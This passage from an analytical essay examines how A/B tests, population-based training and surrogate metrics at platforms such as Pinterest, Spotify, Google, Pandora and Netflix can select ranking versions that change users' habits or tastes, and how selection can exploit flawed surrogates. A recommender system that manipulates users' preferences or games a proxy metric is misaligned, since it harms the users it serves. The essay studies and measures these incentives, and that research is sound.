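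*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in an automated system that bids for advertising space. The reference model, trained only on data from its own deployment, paid 19.58 per click in local currency. A version trained on shared logs paid 9.73, and one trained only on its own share of those logs paid 10.74. Another version, trained on the shared logs without the rival model's records from auctions where the rival had bid more than the new model would have, paid 20.02. But the size of the bias remains uncertain, because the comparison covered one advertiser for three days and the 95% intervals ran from 13 to 32 for the reference model and from 6 to 20 for the version trained on shared logs.

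Brennan and colleagues argue that an A/B test should measure the feedback within each version and suppress the feedback between versions. Such a test would be closer to PBT in the news simulation, where each learner had its own users and data. It would predict the effects of a launch more accurately, but it would also let selection act on more long-term effects on users, including unwanted ones.

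### When the mix of users is still changing

A test can mislead even if each arm has its own data and a fixed group of users. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, by Shichao Ma of Yelp, shows how this can happen when people join and leave at different rates.

In Ma's model, new users arrive in every period and some existing ones leave. Better recommendations make people less likely to leave, but users also differ in ways the recommender can't see. The old version serves one segment well (quality 0.75) and another badly (0.25). Ma simulates a new version that lowers quality for the first segment to 0.70 and raises it for the second to 0.44.

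At first, the new version looks better on both metrics a company might check. According to Ma's formulas, if equal numbers of each type of user arrive, average quality rises from 0.625 to 0.637 and the share of users leaving per period falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. But the service eventually has 3.5% fewer users than before, and average quality falls to 0.611.

This happens because the two segments change at different speeds. The badly served segment loses users quickly, so an improvement soon makes it larger. The other segment is bigger and more loyal, so a slight fall in quality takes many periods to shrink it. The total number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period.

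This error distorts long-term selection more seriously than ending a test before an effect appears. The company measures an improvement in retention and launches a version that lowers retention in the long run. This can happen even if no user's tastes change. In Ma's model, it happens only if the proportional gain in the badly served segment is more than nine times the proportional loss in the other. The error therefore favours versions that produce quick, large gains among badly served users and slow losses among loyal ones.

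PBT could make the same mistake at one ranking, but if a learner kept serving the same audience, PBT would rank it again as its loyal users left. A company gets this later evidence only if it leaves some users on the old version for long enough. Ma also asks whether developers could postpone a decline indefinitely by launching one short-term improvement after another. If they could, the damage might never appear in the company's overall figures.

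The model is theoretical. It applies to mature services that people can freely join and leave, and fits a monopoly or an internal company tool less well. Ma suggests looking for evidence at companies where layoffs or reorganizations have stopped work on a recommender, since the mix of users there could settle.

### A setting that pays off after six weeks

A hypothetical example shows how these differences combine. Suppose a setting immediately lowers clicks per visit by 0.1%. After six weeks of continuous use, people visit 0.3% more often, and this increase lasts for six weeks after the setting is removed. Total clicks are 0.1% lower for the first six weeks and about 0.2% higher afterwards, so the gain makes up for the loss nine weeks after the start.

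| Outer loop | Basis for the choice | What happens to the setting |
|---|---|---|
| PBT, ranking every week | Clicks in the latest week | Usually lost, even if it starts out common |
| PBT, ranking every eight weeks | Clicks in the latest week | Kept as a hyperparameter, but training may remove it as a learned behaviour |
| Two-week A/B test | Clicks | Dropped |
| Two-week A/B test | Return visits | No difference yet, so chance or another metric decides |
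| Two-week A/B test | A surrogate for later visits | Kept if the surrogate predicts the increase |
| Eight-week A/B test | Return visits in the last two weeks | Kept if the test is precise enough |

With weekly rankings, a learner that adopts the setting falls behind the other learners for six weeks, and PBT is likely to overwrite it before the extra visits arrive. PBT can also remove the setting after all 20 learners in a population have had it for a long time. If one learner loses it, that learner gets 0.1% more clicks than the others while its users' habits last. In a typical run with exact rankings, the number of learners without the setting would grow from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and then 20 over six weeks, so none would have it by the time visits start to fall.

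An interval of eight weeks solves this problem, but gradient training may then remove a behaviour stored in the parameters before the models are ranked, because it responds only to the clicks the behaviour loses. Hyperparameters don't have this problem, since gradient training doesn't change them. The dilemma experiment avoided this conflict because its reward came one step later, when REINFORCE had hardly changed the learner.

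A production pipeline with long tests can therefore be better than PBT at selecting for slow effects. It can hold a ranking weight fixed for eight weeks while the models underneath it retrain many times. The test still has to be precise. The estimate of the 0.3% increase in visits will be positive and statistically significant about 85% of the time if its standard error is 0.1%, but only about 17% of the time if its standard error is 0.3%.

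Shared logs can also change the test's result. Suppose the extra visits come from exploration, which helps the model find good new items. If everything the model learns reaches the other arm through the logs, visits rise equally in both arms, and the test shows only the 0.1% loss in clicks per visit. The company then rejects a setting that would have raised visits by 0.3%. If the extra visits come from a new habit instead, less of the gain spreads to the other arm, because its users haven't formed the habit. Selection through shared logs may therefore favour changing users over learning more about the items they might like.

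Even after the setting launches, a later test could lead the company to remove it. Suppose another engineer runs a two-week test without the setting. Clicks per visit rise by 0.1%, and visits stay the same because users haven't yet lost the habit. The removal looks like an improvement, so the company must test it for more than six weeks too to keep the extra visits. The same calculation applies whether people return because they are more satisfied or because they find it harder to stay away.

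## What platforms' own records say about how versions are chosen

Whether a company keeps a setting whose benefits appear only after six weeks depends on how long its tests run and what its engineers measure. Companies seldom publish their launch decisions, but their engineers do describe the process. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account. It reports on a one-day workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities discussed and revised a list of statements about industry practice. The statements draw on published evidence where it exists and otherwise on the participants' experience. They are a better guide to how companies choose versions than to how those versions affect users.

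### Many short tests

Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Booking.com runs over 25,000, Microsoft about 100,000 and Meta hundreds of thousands. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. At 13 organizations that compared their practices in 2019, most experiments lasted two weeks or less. Social media companies can sometimes finish in under a week, while travel sites must wait longer for people to book. At least seven platforms also run some tests of a single feature for three months or more.

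Even weak selection can accumulate over this many tests. Moving the sensational feed to its long-run optimum purely as a side effect took about 3,100 rounds when the company picked the best of ten candidates each time. If each test has only one candidate, which the company launches or drops, the same move takes about 12,000 tests. If a tenth of all tests concern ranking, a company running 10,000 tests a year would need 12 years, and one running 100,000 would need a little over one year. These figures are optimistic about the strength of selection because they assume that effects add up and that engineers never run out of new ideas.

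The workshop's participants all agreed that platforms care most about long-term business results, which they usually review every quarter or year, and that ordinary experiments can't run long enough to observe those results, so companies run short tests and extrapolate. In the workshop's standard example, engineers change a ranking algorithm and must use seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict the effect on daily active users six months later.

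The prediction is one of several inputs to the launch decision. Managers also weigh costs and benefits that the metrics leave out, and they adjust the prediction when they know a test differs from earlier ones. This judgement can weaken or strengthen selection on the metric, depending on what the managers want.

On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its long-term size. If the remaining gap keeps halving every month, a two-week test captures about 28% of the effect and a three-month test about 88%. If tastes for sensational items changed at the same pace, repeated two-week tests would move the feed about a fifth of the way from its stable share of those items to the optimum, and three-month tests about four-fifths. Most tests therefore capture some of the later effect, but a company that wants to choose versions based on the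 rest has to predict it.

### Predicting later behaviour from a short test

The simplest surrogate is the short-run version of the target metric. A company that wants more active days over six months counts active days during the test, and may multiply the difference between the arms by a conversion factor. The workshop found this method hard to beat. At Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Matching a launch decision is easier than predicting the size of an effect, though, and some targets have no short-run version. A one-week test can't measure monthly active users, and few people book a holiday in any given week.

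A *surrogate index* combines several short-term behaviours into one prediction. The company first uses records of past users to fit a function h(S, X), which predicts a user's long-term outcome from their short-term behaviour S and from what the company knew about them beforehand, X. In a new test, engineers apply the function to every user and compare the arms:

predicted long-term effect = average of h(S, X) in arm B − average of h(S, X) in arm A

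Suppose h predicts 10 more active days over the next six months for each day a user is active in the test week, and half a day more for each item they save. If version B raises average activity by 0.01 days and saves by 0.02 per user, the index predicts 0.11 extra active days per user. The company can launch B after a week based on this prediction, before it has observed the benefit.

The prediction is right only if three assumptions hold. The first is that no hidden factor, such as how much free time people have, drives both the short-term behaviour and the long-term outcome. If free time accounted for half the link between them, B's extra activity would add 0.05 days instead of 0.1.

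The second assumption, full mediation, is that the version affects the long-term outcome only through the behaviours in S. A version that slowly reduces trust violates it if people behave normally during the first week. So does a permanent change that keeps affecting users after the test in ways that didn't show up in the first week. The index can therefore select for a change in users only if the change is at least partly visible in their early behaviour.

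Third, the relationship must also hold in the new test. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index built from notification experiments could be very misleading for a ranking experiment.

Many participants doubted that these assumptions held on their own platforms, but two organizations reported that effects on their indices correlated closely with the long-term effects they later measured. An index also tends to have a much narrower confidence interval than the long-term metric, because it leaves out most of the random variation in what users do later. The narrower interval strengthens selection on the predicted outcome whether or not the prediction is right, since it doesn't account for the risk that an assumption is false.

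Companies can also learn surrogates from past experiments. For each test that ran long enough, engineers record its effects on short-term behaviours and on the long-term outcome, then estimate how well the short-term effects predict the long-term one. Meta builds a predictive model this way. The workshop preferred this approach to learning from ordinary usage records, where a short-term behaviour and the long-term outcome may be linked only because some users have more free time. Random assignment rules out that explanation, but engineers must still correct for chance differences between test groups.

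However, the method needs at least as many long experiments as there are behaviours in the index, and many companies have too few. Teams also tend to stop tests early when the results are very good or very bad, so the remaining long tests mostly involve modest effects and include fewer harmful versions to learn from.

A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term metric once a team tries to raise it. One participant gave the example of a company that finds, in past experiments, that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60. A team then sends users a notification every seven days. Engagement rises on day 7 because a notification arrives that day, but the company has no reason to expect the usual benefit on day 60, which falls between the notifications on days 56 and 63. The two were correlated in the past experiments because the versions tested gave people some lasting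 reason to return.

Repeated selection also favours ideas that happen to exploit the surrogate's flaws, even if nobody games it on purpose. The company then steadily selects for a particular behaviour in the first week, which isn't the same as selecting for long-term outcomes.

### Selecting for return visits at Pinterest

Pinterest's engineers have described two projects in which they looked for behaviours that predict return visits, trained ranking models to increase those behaviours, and measured the number of active users in a live test.

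*Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) is about Related Pins, the feed that Pinterest shows below a pin after a user opens it. About half of the site's traffic passes through this feed. The team found that people who soon went back to a pin they had saved were active on more days over the following month, but noted that this might simply be because active people come back sooner.

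The engineers then added an output to the ranking model that predicts whether a user will save a pin and revisit it. A save counts as revisited if the user sees the pin again in their own collection on the same day or opens it there within six days. The label relies mostly on clicks because opening a saved pin was associated with more later activity than scrolling past it. In the formula that orders the feed, the engineers gave this prediction 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save, a number they chose by testing the model on past data.

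The live test ran from 29 April to 26 June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Over the two months, clicks on recently saved pins rose by 1.18% per user, total time on Pinterest by 0.39% and active users by 0.10%. All three increases were statistically significant, and Pinterest deployed the model.

This is a clear case of an outer loop that selects on a long-term metric. Engineers chose a training label because it seemed to predict retention, and kept it after a test in which more people stayed active. The ranking model was never given the number of active users, but its training horizon is longer than before, because its loss now counts events up to six days after a recommendation.

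People may have returned because the feed found them better pins, so the result doesn't show that the new model changed anyone's tastes or habits. But the new label did change what people saved. Saves rose most for topics with high predicted rates of saving and revisiting, such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and fell for some with low rates, such as finance, health and quotes. Jiang and colleagues present this pattern as an explanation of how the model works. It is also an example of selection on one measure changing another, since the aim was to bring people back and the mix of topics shifted as a result.

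In the second project, Wang and colleagues at Pinterest searched for such behaviours more systematically. They studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, looking for behaviours on a given day that preceded a lasting change, defined as at least three active days in each of the following two weeks. About 4% of these users made the change. From 174 measurements of behaviour, the engineers built around 1,000 candidate signals and trained a model to find the most predictive. Given one user who became active and one who didn't, the model correctly identified which was which 65% to 70% of the time.

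The screening shows how easily a company can pick a misleading surrogate. When the team ranked each day's activity against the user's own history, clicking on pins and lightly browsing many categories were both associated with more activity later. When the team instead counted actions per pin shown and compared that rate with the user's recent average, both signals were associated with less activity later. Saves and long chains of related pins were associated with more later activity under either method. The engineers built new training labels from the more reliable signals and tested them on live users. Weekly active users rose by 0.1% after the team added a label that credits a pin with later saves, downloads and screenshots in the same session.

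One of the labels directly rewards a change in user state. It counts a pin outside the user's established interests as a success if the user engages with it, because the team believed that people stay longer if they find new uses for Pinterest. In the test, the share of weekly active users with two or more such uses rose by 0.18%. Many people would welcome this influence. A company can select for broader interests as well as narrower ones, if it believes that broader interests bring people back.

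The project also made it faster to try new candidates. A new label used to take about three weeks to go from idea to experiment, and better data tools cut this to about two days.

Few companies can select on such small changes in retention. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) describes a test at Wantedly, a Japanese job site where recruiters browse recommended candidates and message them. Candidates who had received few messages were more likely to leave, so the engineers moved some of them up the recruiters' lists and judged the change directly by how many candidates stopped using the site.

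After four weeks, with about 3,000 recruiters and 20,000 candidates in each group, the odds of leaving were 4.3% lower under the new ranking. But the p-value was 0.128, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the true effect were that large, the company would need roughly 3.4 times as many candidates to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

### Choosing the weights

Selection could most easily influence users through the weights on predicted actions, since there are few of them and they outlast the models they combine. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that platforms often want weights that maximize long-term retention, but that there is no agreed method for finding them. Learning the weights from experiments takes many large, long tests, so companies can try only a small part of the possible range. Usage records give more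 precise estimates, but differences between users bias those estimates. A full ranking formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

Twitter, now X, has published more than most platforms about the weights it gives to different kinds of engagement. In 2023, it described its ranking model as a neural network with about 48 million parameters that trains continuously on users' interactions and predicts the probabilities of ten kinds of engagement. This training is an inner loop with a short horizon. According to the documentation quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, engineers first set the weights so that each kind of engagement contributed about equally to the average score, which gave rare actions high weights. They then began adjusting the weights to improve platform metrics.

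The outer loop therefore accounts for the difference between the original weights and the later ones. Outsiders can't calculate that difference without knowing how common each action was at the start. For example, the weight on a reply the original author engages with was 150 times the weight on a like, but such replies are much rarer. The quoted passage doesn't name the metrics, so it is evidence of selection by results, but not of selection for retention in particular.

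Twitter appears to have changed the weights often. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023), points out that the company stored the formula separately from the code because engineers needed to adjust it frequently. The published file changed once soon after its release. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026), X's 2026 release still adds up weighted predictions, but the weight on replies fell from 13.5 to 5.0.

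*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found 30 such weights in the company's public code, all with a default of zero. X can change them through switches without rewriting the program, and 22 of them can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000. Even with only two possible values for each weight, there would be more than a billion combinations, far more than any company could test.

The code also has an option, off by default, to multiply the weights by random factors that depend on the user and the day. This variation would let engineers estimate how each weight affects behaviour, much as derivative-free optimization does. But a user's factors would change every day, so a lasting change in the user's habits would affect results under many later settings. As with context swapping, the settings that caused slow effects would lose most of the credit for them.

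Other companies let software search for the weights. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues use a program called HyperOPT, which runs separately from the ranking model's training, to look for weights that improve retention while leaving immediate engagement unchanged. This comes close to selecting versions directly for their long-term effect, because a version can't be chosen for extra clicks alone.

The online shopping company Shopee has automated more of the process. Its system, described by Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Steer*, adjusts seven ranking parameters in a repeating cycle of about four hours:

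1. The system collects three and a half hours of live results from an A/B test.
2. It compares them with what its offline calculations had predicted and updates its estimate of how offline gains translate into sales.
3. A large language model reviews up to 20 earlier rounds and corrects that estimate. It can also change how heavily the search penalizes side effects, such as lost advertising revenue.
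4. A search program tries 5,000 combinations of the seven parameters offline, and the system puts the best one live.

This gives about six rounds a day, compared with one when people did the work. The language model costs 3 to 10 cents per round.

In one country, the system's first 11 rounds lowered sales by 2.4% on average. After the engineers narrowed the search, only one of the next 12 rounds raised both sales and advertising revenue. People then froze the parameters from that round and tested them for seven days, which guarded against the winner's curse. Sales per user rose by 4.15% and advertising revenue by 3.58%, and the company launched the new settings. The winning formula gave high weights to predicted clicks and low weights to predicted orders, although the goal was to sell more.

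Shopee's outer loop runs far more rounds than an ordinary pipeline and stores their results, so in these respects it is more like population-based training. But it selects versions by their sales within a few hours. If user habits responded as slowly as daily active users do on social media, a round of three and a half hours would capture about 0.3% of the eventual change, and the final seven-day test about 15%. Faster automation therefore strengthens selection for immediate results. It would strengthen selection for long-term results only if the system used a surrogate for later behaviour, which the design allows.

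### When the learner has the long-term goal

Some companies put the long-term goal into the learner itself. Spotify's home page has a row of podcasts that the user hasn't heard before. The older system ranked them by the chance that the user would start listening. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, describe its replacement, which multiplies two predictions:

score = chance of starting the podcast if shown × expected number of days of listening to it over the next 60 days, given a start

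The second factor depends on the show and the user's tastes, and is meant to favour podcasts that become part of someone's routine. This score puts the incentive to create listening habits in the ranking objective, so no outer loop is needed to reveal it.

At first the system could learn the second factor only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, so it had no usable data on new releases. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that updates the prediction each day as listening records come in. If many early listeners return in the first week, the system raises its estimate for the full 60 days.

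Simulations with real listening records show why the team didn't use a simpler surrogate. One learner was set to maximize the number of people who came back to a show the next day. For the first 60 days it did about as well as a learner that waited for the complete results. After that, the learner that waited improved, while the other kept selecting poorly. Next-day return poorly predicted which podcasts people would keep listening to, even though the workshop found this kind of short-run measure hard to beat for comparing product versions.

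Spotify compared the delayed and daily-updated methods in a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users. With daily updates, each recommendation on the row led to 7% more days of listening over the following 60 days. For recently released shows, the increase was over 50%. Users started slightly fewer new podcasts per recommendation across the whole row, so a company that judged the test by first listens would have rejected the daily-updated method. After further tests, Spotify adopted it for podcast recommendations to all users.

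Because the learner in a system like this already optimizes for habits, evidence that users form new habits would not show that the outer loop caused them. The same is true of YouTube, whose ranking model trains on a running total of rewards. Spotify's learner, however, credits a recommendation only with later listening to the same podcast, not with making the person more likely to open the app or try other shows. An A/B test that counted all activity on the app would include those effects, so the outer loop could still select for changes in users that the learner's objective leaves out.

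## Long field experiments: do users change, and which versions win?

The best evidence on whether users change comes from randomized experiments that run for months or years, because short tests can't show slow changes and ordinary usage records can't show what caused them. A few companies have published such experiments, mostly on advertisements, notifications or search results, with few on recommended posts. But they measure how people behave once a version has had time to affect them, which a recommender's tests would also have to measure. They also show which version a company would choose if it waited for long-term results.

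### Separating what users learn from what they see

Suppose that after three months, people shown version B click fewer ads than people shown version A. Version B may show worse ads, or people may have learned from it to ignore ads. Google's search-ads team calls a learned tendency to ignore ads "ads blindness" and the opposite "ads sightedness". *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the team measures both.

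The immediate effect of B varies with the season and with other updates to the system, often by more than the whole learned effect. The team found no credible way to model these variations, so it changed the experiment. One group of users sees B throughout. Each day, Google also draws a new group from a large pool of people who otherwise see A, and shows them B for that day. Both groups see the same version on any given day, so a difference in their behaviour must come from what they saw before.

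Let Y(now, before) be the average behaviour of people who see one version now and have been used to another. An ordinary long A/B test measures the left side of this equation:

Y(B, B) − Y(A, A) = [Y(B, A) − Y(A, A)] + [Y(B, B) − Y(B, A)]

The daily group provides Y(B, A), which lets us separate the immediate effect of B on people used to A from the learned effect of prolonged exposure to B. In the feed example, moving from the stable share of sensational items (A) to 0.4 (B) has an immediate effect of −0.009 and a learned effect of +0.013. An ordinary test that ran until tastes had settled would measure only their sum.

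The daily group works much like context swapping, which moves each learner to a new environment at every step. In both cases, a version is never shown to the people it has already changed, so it gets no benefit from having changed them. Krueger and colleagues used context swapping to keep that benefit from influencing the outer loop, whereas Google uses the daily group to measure the benefit.

Google also measures learned behaviour by switching everyone back to A when the test ends. For a while, the groups differ only in their history. In the feed example, this would give a learned effect of 0.009 instead of 0.013, because a stronger taste for sensational items matters less in a feed that shows fewer of them.

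The results are direct evidence that versions change users. In ten experiments that varied the number of ads or the way Google ranked them, people's tendency to click moved gradually towards a new level. The changes roughly fitted exponential curves with a common rate, so people covered a fixed fraction of the remaining distance in each period. According to Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, people learned to ignore ads after seeing irrelevant ones or landing on poor pages, and learned to notice them after good experiences. This link to quality also counts against the worry that the effect comes from a flaw in how Google tracks browsers over time, since there is no reason the effect of such a flaw would vary with the quality of the ads.

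Google then used the learned effect in its decisions. In 2011 it changed its ad-ranking formula to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reports that both users and the business gained. The team also predicts learned effects from short-term measures of quality and uses these predictions to judge ordinary tests.

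This outer loop has therefore selected for a lasting increase in users' willingness to click ads. It did so mainly by showing fewer and better ads, which most people would welcome. But the team's predictions don't cover changes to the page's design, and the team found the learned effects of those changes much harder to understand. A layout that made ads easier to mistake for search results could also change how often people click.

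### Twenty-one months at Pandora

Pandora is an internet radio service that funds free listening with audio ads. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment in which Pandora kept nearly 35 million listeners on fixed ad schedules from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour on average, and a larger control group kept the usual schedule.

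Each extra ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by 2.1%. At first, 1% more ads lowered listening by about 0.02%, but by the end they lowered it by 0.07%. The effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. If it covered the same fraction of the remaining distance to its final size each month, it would have reached half that size after two months and 98% after a year. Users responded to ranking changes on social media about twice as fast, reaching the halfway point in one month according to the workshop on long-term evaluation.

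Goli and colleagues offer two explanations for the delay: listeners may take a long time to notice a small change in the number of ads, or listening may be partly a habit, so that listening less this month makes the service less attractive next month. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it had no group like Google's daily one and no published period in which everyone returned to the same schedule. People who give up on a service also accumulate over time, which would make the effect grow even if nobody's habits changed. Slow growth in an effect is therefore weaker evidence that users changed than Google's comparison is.

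The best version depends on which metric the company uses. Each extra ad per hour raised the share of people paying for the ad-free service by 0.14 percentage points and lowered the share who still listened at all by 0.34 points. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which subscriptions settled in under six months but listening took more than a year. A six-month test would have shown the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening, making ads look better than they were.

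The experiment's randomization mattered as well as its length. When Goli and colleagues ignored the random groups and compared people who happened to hear different numbers of ads, more ads wrongly appeared to reduce subscriptions. A company that learns its surrogates from usage records could get the direction of an effect wrong in the same way.

### When people leave

About 40% of Pandora's lost listening came from people who no longer listened at all in the final month. Another 42% came from the remaining listeners using the service on fewer days, and only 18% from shorter listening on those days. A measure such as hours per active day would have missed most of the loss. It might also have made the remaining listeners look tolerant of ads, because the people who minded ads most had probably left.

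Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, propose a method from Huawei for separating learned behaviour from departures. Let m(t) be the average of some measure among users still active on day t, and S(t) the share of users still active. The method estimates two quantities:

long-term effect = the level that m_B(t) − m_A(t) approaches as t grows

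change in lifetime value = Σₜ [m_B(t) S_B(t) − m_A(t) S_A(t)]

A change's effect in a short test, its long-term effect on active users, and its effect on total clicks per user can differ widely. As an invented example, suppose that under version A people click 10 times a month and 90% of them stay from each month to the next, so an average user clicks 100 times before leaving. Under version B, they click 11 times in the first month and 10 times in every later month, but only 89% stay. A one-month test shows a 10% gain for B. The long-term effect on active users is zero, because those who remain click 10 times a month under either version. But the average user clicks only about 92 times before leaving, 8% fewer than under A.

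The method works with tests of a week or two because users enter them on different days. On any date, some users have had the new version for ten days while others are seeing it for the first time. Google's approach compares each day's newcomers with the first group to enter. Simionato and colleagues combine all pairs of groups with the same gap in exposure, giving more weight to precise comparisons, then extend the fitted curves into the future. In simulations, this halved the width of the 95% interval.

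To test whether the method would prevent a bad launch, the team took two weeks of real clicks from 41,768 users who had all seen the same version, then added an artificial early gain in clicks and artificial later departures. A standard one-week analysis found a gain of 0.32 clicks. The new method estimated a long-term effect of 0.02 and a change in lifetime value of −0.70. Because the effects were artificial, the test checks the arithmetic but doesn't show how often real products behave this way.

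If a company judges versions by the average among active users, a version can win by driving away people who lower that average. Krueger and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a recommender's unpredictable readers leave. Counting everyone assigned to each version, including those who have left, removes this advantage. A long-term effect estimated on active users also does not prove that individuals have changed, because the average can rise when heavy clickers are more likely to stay, even if nobody clicks more than before.

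### Versions that look worse at first

In several published experiments, the early result pointed the wrong way.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only the most relevant notifications | Usage falls | Usage above the control group after a year |
| Facebook removes quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Activity rises, with about 0.4% more posts seen after one month | Activity lower after two years |
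| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout after three months |
| Bing deliberately shows worse results | More searches per session from the first day | People search on 0.3% fewer days over 47 days |

After usage dropped in Facebook's notification test, analysts kept the experiment running for a year only because they had a hunch that people who were happier with the service would eventually use it more. Usage slowly recovered and then passed the control group's, and satisfaction rose too, according to the analysts' post reproduced in *Analytics at Meta* (2023).

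*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* describes the next two cases. Facebook's quality terms lower the rank of posts that its systems classify as low quality, and the terms with the largest effect in the experiment targeted clickbait and "ad farms". Without these terms, people initially saw and did more on the site. After two years the effect had become a decline, but the published accounts don't give its size.

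*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment that gave half of 2.2 million Bing users an older, weaker ranking algorithm. Searches per session rose by about 2% on the first day because people had to rephrase their questions. This would have looked like a success if searches were counted as engagement. Sessions per user also rose for three days, though not significantly, and then declined, but the decline became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. People came back less often, though they didn't abandon Bing at a higher rate.

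In all four cases, the version that looked better at first seems to have eroded something that affects later use, such as trust in the results or willingness to open a notification. Choosing by a long-term metric would have favoured the version that preserved it. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, long tests still reveal an incentive to change users, but here the incentive is to make them more trusting by being more useful. This is the strongest evidence that selection on long-term metrics can be benign. It also reverses the usual worry, since short-term selection favoured the clickbait that long-term selection would have removed.

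But the pressure against clickbait works only if the team waits for long-term results. After a typical two-week test, YouTube's demotion of trashy videos and Facebook's notification filter would probably have looked like losses, and removing Facebook's quality terms would have looked like a gain. A team with a typical pipeline would have made the wrong choice in all three cases unless it had a good surrogate metric or already believed that quality mattered.

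Long-term metrics also don't select against every way of getting attention. Pinterest ran an experiment of more than a year on badges, the counters that appear on an app's icon. Sigerson and colleagues report that badges first raised the number of daily active users by 7%, an effect that later shrank to 2.5%. Pinterest therefore gained by adding a prompt, even though Facebook gained in the long run by interrupting people less. Whether a prompt helps in the long run presumably depends on how quickly people tire of it.

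The largest published long-term effects favour ranking by predicted engagement. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter began keeping a random group on a chronological feed in 2016, and those users later saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. Several other platforms told the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that their chronological groups had lower retention for months or years.

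A company that selects on retention would therefore keep both engagement predictions and quality terms. This is consistent with people returning because the feed is better, since the chronological feeds contained more material from untrustworthy sources (70% more on Facebook). It is also consistent with the ranking being good at forming habits. Clickbait fails over time because people notice that it disappoints them. Selecting on retention would not correct in this way for an influence that people don't notice, or one that makes them want more of the same.

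### How often a longer test changes the decision

Most experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe didn't consider reversals a common problem. They thought that publications exaggerate how often reversals happen because a reversal makes a better story. Reversals cluster in a few areas, including content quality, pricing and games that press players to spend. Google has found that short-run effects are usually at least in the right direction. Microsoft's experimenters reported in 2012 that they could not find one test in which a significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction. But Microsoft's long-run metrics rarely show significant effects, so a reversal would be unlikely to meet that standard.

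The most systematic evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 arms from tests of the company's personalization algorithms. They used a measure of each user's first 14 days to predict the user's average on that measure over 63 days, then checked whether Netflix would have launched the same versions using the predictions as it would using the actual 63-day results. The decisions agreed about 95% of the time. None of the predictions would have led Netflix to launch a version that was significantly harmful at two months.

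The 95% agreement overstates how well the early prediction identifies winners, because most versions had no detectable effect at either point and Netflix would not have launched them anyway. The early prediction identified 65% of the versions that won at two months, and 79% of its predicted winners did win. Together with the 95% agreement, these figures imply that only about 10% of versions won at two months, so a rule that never launched anything would have agreed about 90% of the time. For every 1,000 versions, the early prediction would have identified about 62 of 96 winners, missed 34 and added 17 that were not significantly better at two months.

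The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, which also makes the short and long results more likely to agree. And Facebook's notification test took longer than two months to reverse. Still, the results give a company good reason to prefer short tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need 53% more two-week tests to match the gains from two-month ones, but the shorter cycle could raise its testing capacity by up to 300%.

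Users can still change even when the decision about which version to ship does not. The decision reverses only if the learned effect opposes the immediate effect and is larger. At Pandora, more ads reduced listening from the start, and the effect more than tripled over 21 months. When YouTube made its home page more diverse, more people watched at least one video a day, and the effect kept growing through more than four months of testing, according to Sigerson and colleagues.

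If reversals are rare, learned effects are usually either small compared with immediate effects or in the same direction. To see why, suppose that the two effects are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, with the typical learned effect k times as large as the typical immediate one. The combined effect then has the opposite sign to the immediate effect in a fraction arctan(k)/π of tests. If the two were typically the same size (k = 1), a quarter of results would reverse. For only 5% to reverse, learned effects would have to be about a sixth as large as immediate ones.

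If learned effects are small, the outer loop selects only weakly for versions that change users, however long the tests run. If learned effects reinforce immediate ones, short tests already select for lasting changes in users without measuring them, and longer tests would change few decisions. The published experiments can't settle which case is more common, because companies run long tests mainly on their most important changes. Almost none of the published experiments cover the everyday ranking changes that make up most of the selection.

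### Why retention cannot separate satisfaction from habit

Suppose two versions each raise visits by 0.3%, one by finding better posts and the other by getting people to open the app whenever they feel bored, which many of them regret. Retention is the same in both arms, and a larger or longer test would only measure the 0.3% more precisely. To tell the versions apart, a company needs to measure something on which they differ, such as regret.

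| Measurement | Better posts | Stronger habit | Changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention during the test | Up | Up | Up |
| "Was this worth your time?" | Up | Same or down | Often up |
| Visits after everyone returns to the old version | Up for a while, if trust has grown | Up for a while | Depends on what the old version shows |
| Choices from the same neutral feed | Same | Same | Different |

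The rows distinguish the cases only when read together. They give expectations for simple cases, and a real version could do all three things at once.

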